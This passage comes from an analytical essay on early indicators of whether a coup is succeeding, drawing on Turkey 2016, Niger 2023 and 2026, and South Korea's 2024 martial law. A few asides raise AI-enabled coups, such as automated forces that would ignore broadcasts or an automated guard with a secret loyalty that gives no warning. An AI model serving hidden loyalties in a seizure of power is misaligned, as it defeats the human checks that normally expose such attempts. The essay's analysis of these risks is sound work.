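That was far from the EU source's confidence in the plotters. The source was partly right about their rank, though. Esen and Gumuscu describe them as mostly brigadier generals and colonels, but the government later arrested 151 of the country's 358 generals and admirals. An observer at midnight could not have known how many generals were involved, and should have treated these figures as rough guesses.

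### Broadcasts, phones and loudspeakers

Singh's example of how to defeat a coup is Spain in February 1981. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform, with all his medals, and declared his opposition to the officers attempting it. Singh credits the broadcast with defeating the coup. That fits his coordination account, but it also fits the election account, because the king, like the Japanese emperor in 1936, may have had an authority that soldiers would not defy. We cannot tell from the broadcast alone whether officers obeyed him or followed one another.

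Erdoğan's call asked civilians to go outside, whereas the king appeared in military uniform and addressed a question that soldiers had to settle. The nearest Turkish equivalent to the king's appearance may be the two commanders' statements at 02:00, from which other officers learned directly what senior colleagues had chosen.

Private messages are worse than a broadcast at creating common knowledge. Suppose that ten commanders will resist a coup only if all of them do, and that each has a 90% chance of reading a text message within the hour. The chance that all ten read it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A commander who has read it can be only 39% sure (0.9⁹) that the other nine have too, and he doesn't know whether they think he has. If all ten are certain to be watching the same channel, and each knows this, then each knows that the others have seen the message and that they know he has.

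The plotters' WhatsApp group helped committed plotters coordinate, because members could see what their colleagues were reading. But it could not show undecided generals elsewhere in Turkey that the army was changing sides. The plotters needed television for that, and the newsreader they put on air looked frightened.

Private messages did work for the government. Esen and Gumuscu report that the ruling party's office in Mamak, a district of Ankara, assembled its staff within fifteen minutes of the first news. Within half an hour it had reached 105,000 members by text message and social media, and thousands of people blocked the gate of the local army base before the tanks could leave. The party had about ten million members and held neighbourhood meetings every week, so a member who received a text could guess who else had received it and where they would go. Members therefore already had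 much of the shared expectation that a broadcast normally has to create.

The loudspeakers created common knowledge on a smaller scale. Anyone who heard the *sela* at one in the morning knew that the whole street could hear it. Turkey had more than 86,000 mosques, and the plotters had no central way to switch off their loudspeakers. One plotter asked the group whether there was any way to stop the calls, and they managed to silence at least one mosque.

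Phones mattered most in combination with television. They made it hard to cut Erdoğan off from the country, but his video call to one journalist reached the public only when CNN Türk broadcast it. *Hashtag publics, networked framing and the July 2016 'coup' in Turkey* (Demirdis, Vicari and Reilly, 2023) states that most citizens learned of the attempt from that call. Dogan Media Group, which owned CNN Türk, had often been a target of Erdoğan's party. Esen and Gumuscu think this made the call more damaging to the plotters, who needed the support of his secular opponents. The group's history with the party would also have made it less plausible that the call was faked, which matters more now that such calls are easy to fake.

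The capture of one station is therefore weak evidence that a coup is succeeding. Observers can learn more from whether the plotters' opponents still have any channel that large numbers of people follow at the same time. This test would remain useful in an AI-enabled coup as long as the outcome depended on what people decided. Automated units would not change sides because of a broadcast, so if the plotters relied mainly on them, their opponents' broadcasts might harm them much less than in 2016.

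### Why the attempt failed

Esen and Gumuscu argue that the plotters lost the media battle first, then their momentum when people took to the streets. The Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Facts on the July 15th Coup Attempt* (2016) also gives the media a key role, though the government had an interest in portraying a united country. On this view, the indicators are which channels stay on air and how soon the government replies. Yıldırım spoke before the plotters' first statement appeared, and Erdoğan spoke within minutes after their second, so officers never heard only the plotters' side. However, plotters with little support in the army would probably have struggled even if they had controlled every channel.

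Of the possible reasons the coup failed, resistance by loyal commanders and police is the best documented in the plotters' own messages. At 22:09 a colonel wrote that they had to take the commander of the First Army hostage. The plotters sent four cadets to seize him and later tried to lure him to a military school, but they never caught him. Reinforcements did not come because the corps the plotters had counted on ignored their orders. Police stopped a battalion on its way from Lüleburgaz and arrested its commander, and some units the plotters had thought were on their side turned against them. An observer who favours this explanation would watch which senior commanders are free and whether units outside the plot move when the plotters call them.

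Officials' promises to the plotters are a much poorer guide to whether a coup is succeeding. At 22:06 the plotters heard that the "vast majority" of the Istanbul police chief's deputies had complied, and a colonel sent the police his affection. Within hours police were fighting the plotters and arresting their men. People facing armed soldiers have good reason to say they agree, and even the plotters, who had far better information than any journalist, mistook this for support.

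The reason the reinforcements stayed away is less clear. The messages about their refusal seem to date from after 01:00, when Erdoğan had spoken and crowds were out. The commanders may have been loyal all along, which would fit the view of a coup as a battle, or they may have waited to see who was winning, which would fit Singh's view. Either way, human commanders had to decide, and observers could see their decisions in what their troops did. Observers would lose this indicator if AI systems that obeyed the plotters replaced those troops.

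*How Erdogan's mass appeal saved him on coup night* (Trouillaud, 2016) attributes Erdogan's survival more to his followers' devotion than to his security forces. On this account, the indicators are how many people come out, whether they reach the barracks before the troops leave, and whether soldiers are willing to shoot them. In Sakarya, civilians overran the soldiers at the governor's house. The soldiers' commander had told the group that his men could not keep the crowd out even if they shot a few people.

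Elsewhere the crowds achieved less by themselves. On the Bosphorus Bridge an officer reported that his men had shot 20 or 30 people, and the soldiers stayed for nearly five more hours. In Taksim Square low-flying jets brought calm for a while. Crowds probably mattered most where police or party organisers were working with them. Esen and Gumuscu report that local authorities in Istanbul alone used about 6,000 trucks and earthmovers as barricades. They also cite a survey from 26 July, in which 57% of those who had gone out before Erdoğan's call were party members. Respondents may have overstated their part in a victory won ten days earlier, but the figure suggests that the party was already bringing people onto the streets before he appeared on television.

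A last explanation is that the plotters started too soon. TRT World (2024), part of the state broadcaster, reports that leaks made them launch early, and Tuğal (2016), in *Turkey's Disaster*, also thinks they acted prematurely. A premature start would produce haste and confusion. The officers were still exchanging phone numbers while their units were on the road, and they worried about traffic jams because it was Friday evening. Outsiders could see the jams and the odd hour but not the plotters' confusion, so this explanation would have been less useful to them that night than it is in hindsight.

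The early start cannot easily explain all the other failures, though it could also have caused them by leaving senior officers awake and reachable, the streets full and the private channels untouched. Cook (2016) argues in *Turkey Has Had Lots of Coups. Here's Why This One Failed* that the plotters misjudged how their country had changed, and starting a few hours later would not have corrected that. Their support in the army was too narrow for a quick victory, and everyone else was able to learn this from live television while there was still time to resist.

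## Niger 2023 and 2026: who holds the leader and whom the guard obeys

The Turkish plotters never caught their president, but so much else went wrong for them that it is hard to say how much this mattered. Two attempts in Niamey, the capital of Niger, allow a closer comparison. In July 2023 the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and he has not returned to power. In August 2026 soldiers attacked the same palace, the guard fought them off, and General Abdourahamane Tiani, who had led the 2023 coup, kept power. (Some reports spell his name Tchiani.)

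### July 2023: the guard detains Bazoum

On 26 July 2023 a Reuters journalist saw military vehicles blocking the palace entrance. Staff inside could not reach their offices, according to Alwihda Info's *Niger : des soldats bloquent l'accès au Palais présidentiel*, and nobody outside knew whether Bazoum was in the building. Some sources reported talks between him and mutinous soldiers. The government at first attributed the trouble to a "mood swing" among the guards, according to Africanews' *Coup d'etat, mutiny, what we know about the events in Niger* (2023).

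Late that evening, soldiers announced on state television that they had ended Bazoum's government. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, counted ten high-ranking officers among them, from the main branches of the security forces. Their presence suggested wide support but did not prove it, because an officer can appear in his service's uniform without his commander's consent. Africanews' *Mutinous soldiers claim to have overthrown Niger's president* (2023) reported that the guard had detained Bazoum, but that it was not known where he was or whether the rest of the military backed the mutiny.

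That evening, the leader's capture alone would have justified putting the coup's chance of success at about 84%, going by Matthews's figure for captured leaders, although that figure excludes coups that the guard helped to plan. The next day the chief of staff of the armed forces endorsed the takeover, and the command said it did so to avoid bloodshed. Tiani, who had headed the guard since 2011, spoke on television as the junta's leader on 28 July. An observer who wanted official confirmation of a ringleader's name and rank would have had to wait two days.

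Even then some people thought the outcome was open. An analyst told AP that the guard and the army were still negotiating over who should be in charge (Irish Examiner, *Niger general who led coup asks for support*), and a Western military official thought fighting could erupt. The French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, called it an "attempted coup" because "we do not regard things as definitive". She hoped to talk the plotters into backing down, so she had reason to use the phrase even if she privately expected the coup to succeed. Five days later the junta had held power for a week, which makes the coup a success by Powell and Thyne's rule.

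### August 2026: the guard fights for Tiani

Shooting began at about one in the morning on Saturday 29 August 2026 around Air Base 101, which shares a site with Niamey's civilian airport. Jihadists had attacked the airport in January and June, and a security source blamed "terrorists" again, according to *Mutinous soldiers attack airport, presidency in Niger capital, sources say* (Reuters, in TimesLIVE, 2026). But a resident who heard gunfire at about seven told AFP that the weapons were "not the kind that terrorists on motorbikes can carry", as quoted in *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport* (Ehigiator, 2026).

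By about ten local time, two security sources and a diplomat had told Reuters that loyal troops seemed to have secured the palace, that the airport was still contested, and that mutineers had taken state television. Reuters could not verify any of this. AFP reported that the channel went off the air for just over an hour and was back by ten. AP's first report, carried in ETV Bharat's *Niger Defense Minister Says Soldiers Attempted Predawn Mutiny* (2026), gave the length of the outage as "a few hours". A security source also told AFP that the presidential guard had pushed back soldiers who tried to enter the palace.

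The defence minister, General Salifou Mody, then said in a statement on state television that government forces had "gradually" regained control. At about midday the mutineers in the base circulated an anonymous recording claiming to have dissolved the country's institutions, according to Radio France Internationale's reporting, relayed in Xibaaru's *Niger : La mutinerie à Niamey prend fin après une journée de combats* (2026). In the afternoon the guard tried to force its way into the base and came under heavy fire. Some mutineers surrendered after talks, and by early evening the guard had retaken the base with Russian help.

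Confirmation that the government had regained the whole base took longer. AsiaOne's *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026) reports that AP could not establish this independently. Three security sources confirmed it to Reuters on Sunday, according to *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026).

The table gives the earliest point at which an outside observer could have seen each indicator. Times are local.

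| Indicator | July 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the leader | Evening of 26 July: plotters hold Bazoum | About 10:00 on 29 August: palace reportedly secure, Tiani unseen |
| The guard's side | 26 July: against the president | 29 August, during the day: for the president |
| Army command or defence ministry | 27 July: command endorses the coup | Early afternoon of 29 August: minister condemns the mutineers |
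| Uncommitted units | 28 July: army still bargaining with the guard | 30 August: some units on the move, side unknown |
| Foreign forces | Threats only, until a deadline passed in early August | 29 August: Russian forces help to retake the base |

### Telling a loyal guard from a disloyal one

Soldiers blocked the way into Niger's presidential palace in both 2023 and 2026. They were imprisoning the president in 2023 and protecting the president in 2026, but a photograph of armoured vehicles at the gate would have looked much the same.

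The most visible difference was gunfire. In 2023 Tiani's men were already inside the palace, so they did not have to storm it. In 2026 the attackers had to fight their way in, so prolonged shooting near the palace meant that someone was still defending it. A guard that resists is therefore easier to identify than one that has changed sides, which can appear to be doing its normal job for some hours. An observer who sees the palace sealed off without gunfire should check whether the president's staff can get in and whether anyone has heard from him.

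The guard's record would have misled an observer who took it as proof of loyalty in 2023. In March 2021, two days before Bazoum's inauguration, soldiers from a nearby air base tried to seize the palace, and the guard drove them off with heavy fire. The shooting lasted about half an hour, according to a witness in allAfrica's *Niger*. General Tiani already commanded the guard then, and he led it in overthrowing Bazoum little more than two years later.

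Who holds the leader and which side the guard takes are also overlapping evidence, much like rank and capture, because a guard that turns on the president can usually detain him at once. An observer in 2023 should have given the two together less weight than two independent signs.

Bazoum could still speak to foreign presidents from captivity. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that he had spoken to Bazoum repeatedly and that Bazoum was in good health. But these calls were private, unlike the one that CNN Türk broadcast for Erdoğan, and Bazoum's captors controlled the state broadcaster, so he could not rally his own army.

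### The army command and the units that wait

After the guard detained Bazoum, the army could still have attacked it, but the chief of staff's endorsement of the coup made that much less likely. On the battle account, this mattered because the guard no longer faced the strongest force available to oppose it. Every officer learned at once which side the chief of staff had chosen, which matters on the coordination account. Officers may also have had in mind Niger's coups of 1999 and 2010, to which Crisis Group compares 2023. A single branch of the military seized power in those coups too.

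The command said it backed the coup to avoid bloodshed, so it may not have approved of the coup and may simply have been unwilling to attack whoever held the palace. This resembles Singh's description of an officer whose first concern is to avoid a fight between comrades. The stated reason also suggests that Bazoum's capture helped bring about the endorsement, because any assault would have put his life at risk. The endorsement was still worth waiting for, since the army might have decided to attack anyway, but it was not independent of what observers had learned the night before.

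By the evening of 27 July, Bazoum was unlikely to return to power, but it was less clear which officers would rule. The bargaining that AP described on 28 July was about that question. Mody, a former chief of staff whom Bazoum had demoted in March, became the junta's second in command. His appointment may have been part of what the army received in return for its support. Analysts who describe a coup as "still in flux" may mean only that its winners are arguing over posts.

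Mody's statement as defence minister in 2026 was weaker evidence than the endorsement of 2023. As with Yıldırım's statement in Turkey, what he said mattered less than his ability to get it onto television. The army command may also have been less united than he implied. *Niger appoints new chief of staff after thwarted mutiny* (Oduah, 2026) reports that on 11 September Tiani dismissed the chief of staff of the armed forces, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, without giving a reason. Tiani may have doubted him. He may also have been making a concession to angry troops, because a junior officer had confronted Barmou in 2025 over the conduct of the war against the jihadists, as the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou recalls in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

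Neutral units are the hardest to observe, because a garrison that stays in barracks isn't news. An observer also has to know who holds the leader before judging which side their inactivity helps. In 2023 every hour in which no garrison marched on the palace helped the plotters, who held it. In 2026 the same inactivity would have helped Tiani, because his guard held the palace and the mutineers needed other units to join them.

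Troop movements are easier to see but not always easier to interpret. After the loyalists had gained the upper hand at the airport, Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, a security research group, told AP that some forces were heading for the capital and that it was unclear whom they meant to support. Since those forces might have backed either side, the right response at that point was to treat the outcome as less certain than the fighting at the base suggested.

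### Foreign threats and foreign action

France had 1,500 soldiers in Niger in July 2023 and ran joint operations with the Nigerien army, but the French soldiers did not intervene. West African governments threatened to use force if the junta did not reinstate Bazoum by a deadline, but they never attacked. The junta ignored the deadline, closed the country's airspace and accused foreign powers of preparing an attack, according to Africanews' *Niger analyst says situation stems from weak leadership* (2023).

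The neighbouring governments' threat to invade was poor evidence that the coup would fail, partly because it came so late. The army command had endorsed the coup before those governments set their deadline, and by the time it expired the junta had been in power for more than a week. A credible threat on the first evening might have made officers hesitate to join. By August they had joined, and an invading force would have had to fight the whole army, not just the guard. The National's *There's little the West, or even West Africa, can do* (2023), an opinion piece from 4 August, judged that the coup leaders had consolidated their hold on power.

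Russia's part in 2026 was different because its forces fought. The Africa Corps, a paramilitary force under Kremlin control, gave the loyalists air and ground support, according to analysts and diplomats who spoke to AP. Its headquarters are at Base 101, according to Benin Web TV's *Niger : une mutinerie de militaires matée à Niamey* (2026), so it did not have to deploy from abroad, and the mutineers had in effect attacked the Russians' own quarters. Bakary Sambe, director of the Timbuktu Institute, told the same outlet that the base's Nigerien commanders had asked for Russian help. If he is right, the request did not depend on Tiani being free to make it.

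Russian help seems to have been less decisive in saving Tiani than Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* (2026) suggests. The paper stresses his reliance on the Russians to suppress the plotters, but loyal troops seem to have secured the palace by ten in the morning, and the clearest reports of Russian involvement concern the recapture of the base that evening. The attack on Tiani had probably failed by then, though the Russians may have been fighting earlier than the reports show. The Nigerien and Russian governments had an interest in advertising their partnership, and Sambe observed that both were claiming the success.

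Observers should watch whether foreign troops or aircraft move, and how soon, because early action can help defeat a coup, as Nigeria's did in Benin in 2025. The presence of a foreign garrison is not an indicator in itself, since Niger had one in both years.

### Misleading signs in 2026

During or just after the fighting, social media users spread a rumour that Colonel-Major Ahmed Sidian, commander of the National Guard (a separate force from the presidential guard), had defected or resigned. The National Guard denied this on 30 August, saying that he was still at his post and that its loyalty was unfailing, according to Alwihda Info's *Niger : la Garde nationale dément la défection de son haut commandant* (2026). In a coordination game, a false report like this could lead other officers to change sides.

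The denial was not strong evidence either. It came from the institution rather than from Sidian himself, and it appeared the morning after the base fell, when any commander had good reason to profess loyalty to the winner. Turkey's navy chief took a greater risk in 2016 by declaring his position at two in the morning, before the result was certain. An observer who hears during an attempt that a commander has defected should wait for him to speak, or for his troops to act in a way that fits the report, before changing the estimate much.

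Government supporters also produced false reports. Before dawn on 29 August, Bana Wagana Ibrahim, a member of Niger's consultative council, wrote on Facebook that security forces had the situation at the base under control. A Reuters witness then heard more gunfire and heavy explosions. Official descriptions of the mutineers were no better a guide to the outcome. State television called them "moody soldiers", much as Bazoum's government had spoken of a mood swing three years earlier, but only the later government survived.

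Tiani's absence was the easiest sign to misread. On Wednesday 2 September, four days after his side had won, he had still not appeared or issued a statement, according to Africanews' *Thousands rally to back Niger authorities after thwarted mutiny* (2026). By the standard Singh applied to Maduro's twelve-hour delay in 2019, Tiani should have been in serious trouble. He had reappeared by 18 September, when he received a delegation from Burkina Faso and Mali at the palace, according to Tamtaminfo's *Le Burkina et le Mali réaffirment leur solidarité à Niamey* (2026).

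His silence probably did him little harm because the guard was fighting for him and a minister could still speak for the government on television. It might have hurt him more if the garrisons had stayed undecided for longer. Bazoum was also out of sight in 2023, as a prisoner, so a leader can be absent whether a coup succeeds or fails. Proof that somebody holds the leader is more informative. In 2023, foreign leaders who had spoken to Bazoum confirmed that he was a captive. According to AFP's analysis in eNCA's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion*, the 2026 mutineers never made a public statement, presumably not counting the anonymous recording.

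Crowds were no better a guide, because both times they came out for the side that held the palace. Several hundred people demonstrated for the plotters the day after Bazoum's detention, and hundreds rallied for the junta during the fighting in 2026. Unlike the crowds in Turkey, they may have followed the balance of force more than they changed it.

### How far the comparison goes

The city, the palace and the guard were the same in both attempts, but much else differed. Bazoum was an elected president and Tiani a military ruler. A general with his own armed unit led the 2023 coup, while Ben Hammou describes the men of 2026 as junior officers and frontline soldiers. An observer who knew the attackers' rank and that they had not caught Tiani, but nothing about the guard, would have put their chances at roughly 25% to 31%, as in Turkey. The Russians fought in 2026, whereas the French had stayed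 out in 2023.

In March 2021 the guard defended an elected government and the attackers lost, so a loyal guard can evidently save elected and military rulers alike. The guard's side won in all three cases, but that is a small sample. If the guard's choice had no effect and each attempt had an even chance of succeeding, there would still be a one in eight chance of the guard being on the winning side all three times. The better reason to trust this indicator is that we can see in each case how the guard's choice affected the result, since the guard controlled access to the leader.

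It is also unclear whether the 2026 revolt was a failed coup. Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) calls it an attempted coup, while the government called it a mutiny. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) concludes that the public evidence does not yet establish an organised plan to take power. The attack on the palace suggests a coup attempt, as does the recording, if genuine. But if the soldiers only wanted better equipment or different commanders, their revolt would not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition. An observer that night did not need to settle this, because the practical question was whether Tiani would keep power.

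The comparison cannot separate the effect of Tiani's rank from that of his command of the guard. He was a general in 2023, but so were men who had no troops inside the palace. He also needed his men to go along with him, and any of them could have warned Bazoum. An automated guard with a secret loyalty might give no such warning, and observers would then learn that it had changed sides only when it acted. They could still ask whether the president was free, and the answer would matter as long as other people were waiting for his orders.

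## South Korea 2024: how institutions respond in the first hours

In Turkey and Niger, soldiers tried to remove a leader, so an observer could ask whether they held him and whom his guard obeyed. Neither question helps much with a self-coup. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea was free, in office and in command of the armed forces when he declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. He had to stop the National Assembly, where his opponents had a majority, from voting to end it. At about one in the morning 190 members voted to do so, and martial law ended at 04:30.

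### The decree and the orders behind it

The martial law command issued a decree that suspended political activity, put the media under its control and allowed arrests without warrants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). The decree also banned the National Assembly's activities. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law but requires him to lift it if a majority of all 300 Assembly members demand it, which the ban would have made impossible. Anyone who knew the constitution could therefore tell from the decree that Yoon was exceeding his powers, and that the outcome would probably depend on whether 151 members could meet.

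Most of the orders given that night stayed secret until the trials. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection, and Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason* gives the judgment in English. The court found that special forces had orders to clear the Assembly building and let nobody else in. Defence minister Kim Yong-hyun read the head of military counterintelligence a list of 14 people to arrest. The arrest teams understood that they were to start with Speaker Woo Won-shik, opposition leader Lee Jae-myung and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party.

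The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, The Korea Herald's translation of the verdict, Yoon told the special warfare commander, Kwak Jong-geun, that the Assembly seemed to lack a quorum, so soldiers should break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Yoon also phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall and others never got in. Yoon's lawyers disputed Kwak's testimony, but the court accepted it, Asia Business Daily reported.

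The interior minister passed on orders to cut power and water to media outlets, according to Al-Ahed News' *Yoon Suk Yeol Given Life Sentence Over Martial Law Attempt*, but the main broadcasters stayed on air all night.

### What an observer could conclude before the vote

An observer relying on the record of self-coups by elected leaders would have initially put the chance of success at 80% or more. That figure was only a rough guide for a rich democracy, but much of what people could see at midnight seemed to support it. The president had declared martial law on television, police had closed the National Assembly's gates, and soldiers were arriving by helicopter. No serving minister or general had publicly opposed him.

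Some of them had doubts that outsiders could not see. The Korea Times' *Special counsel indicts ex-JCS chief over martial law involvement* (2026) reports testimony that aides to Kim Myung-soo, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned him several times that the declaration was flawed and that the troops should leave the Assembly. Prosecutors say he did nothing, while he says the defence minister had taken control of the troops and sidelined him. Either way, the country's most senior officer gave observers no sign of these doubts.

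The evidence against Yoon's success was less dramatic. Lawmakers kept getting into the building, and Lee Jae-myung streamed his own climb over the fence. The leaders of both main parties had condemned the decree and were still free. In a self-coup, the nearest equivalent to capturing the leader is capturing the people who can lawfully stop him, and Yoon's forces had caught none of the three they wanted most. The most useful indicator was the number of members in the chamber, which Yoon also seems to have been tracking, judging by his order to Kwak.

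An observer at half past midnight had good reason to put Yoon's chances of success below 80%, but not to conclude that the attempt would fail. Soldiers had just broken windows to get into the National Assembly building, and nobody outside knew how far they would go.

### Why the vote mattered

All 190 members present voted to end martial law. Their unanimity means little, because members who supported Yoon could stay away. It matters more that some members of the ruling party voted against their own president, as Dayton Daily News' *Yoon Suk Yeol removed as South Korea's president over short-lived martial law* notes. The total was only 39 more than the constitution required, so the motion would have failed if soldiers and police had kept out or removed another 40 members.

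The Assembly's vote mattered because it changed what soldiers and officials could lawfully do, whereas legislatures often condemn things without any effect. In the earlier algebra, an officer's loyalty to the government, *d*, raised his threshold for joining plotters to 1/2 + *d*/(2*s*), where *s* is his stake in ending on the winning side. In a self-coup the president heads the government, so at first the officer's loyalty favours the president, and he obeys if he puts the president's chances above 1/2 − *d*/(2*s*). Once the Assembly has lawfully demanded an end to martial law, the same respect for legal authority counts against the president, and the threshold rises to 1/2 + *d*/(2*s*).

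If *d* is a fifth of *s*, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6. An officer who puts the president's chance of success at 0.5 would then obey before the vote and stop after it, even if his forecast stayed the same. His forecast would probably fall too, because television showed the vote live and he could assume that other officers were watching. He could also stop without declaring himself a rebel, which made it much safer to be among the first to stop.

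The legal force of the National Assembly's vote to end martial law would not have been enough on its own. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament, and its members voted to remove him. They had a constitutional basis for doing so, but Yeltsin's government controlled state television and cut off power and telephones to the parliament building. On 4 October army tanks shelled the building, and Yeltsin stayed in power. An observer should therefore check whether the people carrying out the leader's orders have seen the legislature's vote and begun to act on it.

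Nobody has measured how often legislatures manage to vote against a self-coup in progress. Suppose, using invented figures, that legislatures hold a binding public vote against the coup in 5% of self-coups that succeed and 40% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is then 5/40, or 1/8. Starting odds of 4 to 1 that the coup succeeds would fall to 1 to 2, so even after such a strong indicator the leader would still have about a 33% chance of success.

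### From the vote to the president's announcement

Soldiers began to leave the Assembly soon after the vote, but martial law remained in force. The constitution required Yoon to lift it, but he said nothing in public for more than three hours. Shortly before 04:30 he announced on television that he would comply, and the cabinet approved the decision.

Meanwhile, some of his supporters had not given up. The district court found that after the vote, the defence minister discussed countermeasures with Noh Sang-won, a former military intelligence commander, and others. Prosecutors allege that the army's chief legal officer boarded a bus from army headquarters to join the martial law command, knowing that the Assembly had voted, according to Seoul Shinmun's *종합특검, “서강대교 넘지 말라” 조성현 대령 ‘내란 가담혐의’ 기소* (2026).

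Yoon later claimed that he had always been ready to respect a vote against him and had meant martial law as a warning. If that were true, the vote would have settled the matter at once. But his order to drag the lawmakers out contradicts the claim, and the district court found that he and Kim Yong-hyun had no plan for withdrawing the troops. The Constitutional Court rejected the idea of martial law as a warning, as Eungi Hong, a South Korean judge who translated the impeachment decision, stresses in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*.

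None of this was public at two in the morning. An observer could see that soldiers were leaving and that the president was silent, and should have thought the attempt much more likely to fail than succeed. The soldiers' departure confirmed that the vote was having an effect, but it was not independent evidence of failure, because the vote had helped cause it. The remaining danger was that Yoon would send other units or order new arrests. Any troops moving towards the Assembly would have been a reason to revise the estimate sharply.

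Yoon kept the powers of his office even after 04:30. A first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted it. The second passed a week later by 204 votes to 85, with 12 ruling-party members in favour, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*. The self-coup had already failed by then, since the illegal measure was no longer in force, but the separate question of whether Yoon would lose office took four months to settle.

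### Slow and partial obedience

The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". The best-documented example is also the most disputed. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun commanded the 1st Security Group of the Capital Defence Command, which is responsible for protecting Seoul. The times of his orders come from Seoul Shinmun, from Segye Ilbo's *서강대교 넘지마라” 조성현 대령 결국 재판행…내란 혐의* and from Herald Business' *Was 'Suhoshin TF' organized in advance for martial law?*

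| Time | Inside the Capital Defence Command | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 21:48 | Commander tells Cho to bring a counterterrorism unit to headquarters | Nothing unusual |
| 22:27 | | Yoon declares martial law |
| 23:10 | The first of Cho's troops leave for the Assembly | Lawmakers and citizens are heading there too |
| 23:17 | Cho tells his units to take batons | |
| 00:43 | Commander tells Cho to drag out the lawmakers | Soldiers are in the building, lawmakers in the chamber |
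| About 01:00 | Cho tells troops on their way to wait at Sogang Bridge | The Assembly votes |
| 04:30 | | Martial law ends |

Cho says that he recognised the order of 00:43 as illegal and urged his commander to reconsider. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025, and the first special counsel to investigate martial law decided not to charge him because he had contributed decisively to ending it early. In August 2026 a second special counsel charged him with insurrection. Prosecutors claim that he supported the operation until the Assembly voted. Segye Ilbo reports that prosecutors have a recording in which he tells a caller, thought to be his commander, that he will continue the operation.

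If Cho stopped his troops before the vote, his hesitation helped the Assembly to finish and was separate evidence that the attempt was failing. But if he stopped them a few minutes later, after the vote, he was reacting to it, and his hesitation added little evidence. Two teams of investigators with access to phone records and witnesses have reached opposite conclusions about when he stopped them. Somebody watching soldiers wait at a bridge could not have known whether their colonel was refusing an order, hedging or delayed by traffic.

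It's safer to look at what a unit has failed to do than to guess why. By 12:45 a.m., special forces had broken into the building, but the lawmakers were still in the chamber. The delay was visible on television and was evidence of weakness, whatever the cause.

The police were just as hard to read. They restricted access to the Assembly, relaxed the restrictions for a time and then sealed it. Mok Hyun-tae, who headed the police guard there, kept obeying the order to blockade the building but quietly let some lawmakers and officials through. The district court took this into account but still sentenced him to three years in prison. An officer who cannot tell who will win has reason to obey only partially, because he can later describe this to either side as loyalty. Partial obedience probably suggests that the attempt is failing, since officers who are sure a leader will succeed have good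 reason to look keen, but it is weak evidence.

The district court found that Yoon himself ordered the troops not to carry live ammunition, so an observer who took their restraint as a refusal to obey would have been partly wrong. All of these signs also depend on the soldiers and police being human, since automated forces might not hesitate.

### Why the attempt failed

The National Assembly was the only institution that worked in time, and it needed its members to reach the building to vote down martial law. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* gives much of the credit to institutions, especially the 1987 constitution, which gave the Assembly this power. That is right about the Assembly but too generous to institutions in general. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office before the declaration, but several later testified that he simply informed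 them of his decision, according to Kim (2026), *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. The Supreme Court judged in November 2026 that the meeting was little more than a formality, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. The military high command did not stop him either, and the courts became involved only later.

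Poor preparation best explains why the Assembly was able to vote. The district court called the measures "too crude and poorly prepared" to be the result of long planning and found that Yoon decided only on 1 December to use force against the Assembly if necessary. To preserve secrecy, the defence minister gave his commanders hints rather than full instructions, and they half expected that nothing would happen. The first of Cho's troops set out 43 minutes after the televised declaration. If Yoon had surrounded the Assembly building before he went on television, he might well have prevented the vote.

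Some evidence points to earlier planning. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court gave Yoon 23 years in prison for ordering drones into North Korean airspace around October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). In February 2024 the Capital Defence Command set up the unit that Cho later had to mobilise, and investigators suspect it was meant for martial law from the start. These claims and the district court's view could both be true, since Yoon may have spent months looking for a pretext but only days planning how to stop the Assembly.

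The effects of the soldiers' reluctance and the crowds are difficult to separate, because unwillingness to hurt people matters most when people are in the way. Cho's reported reason for halting his troops was that citizens and his own men might get hurt. The crowd only had to slow the soldiers until the Assembly had voted, not defeat them as the crowd in Sakarya did in 2016. The order to drag out the lawmakers reached Cho less than twenty minutes before the vote.

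Open communications helped bring lawmakers and citizens to the building, though most lawmakers would have known where to go without them. Communications were probably more important after the vote. If broadcasters had been off the air, soldiers elsewhere would have heard of the vote only from their commanders, who could have denied it or called it invalid.

All four explanations seem partly right, but preparation deserves the most weight. It gave the lawmakers a head start of two and a half hours, reluctant soldiers and a crowd helped them keep it, and the constitution made it enough to win.

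### The trials

Yoon has appealed against his life sentence for insurrection. The appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). A separate seven-year sentence became final in July 2026. It covers his treatment of the cabinet, a falsified proclamation and his use of presidential guards to resist arrest.

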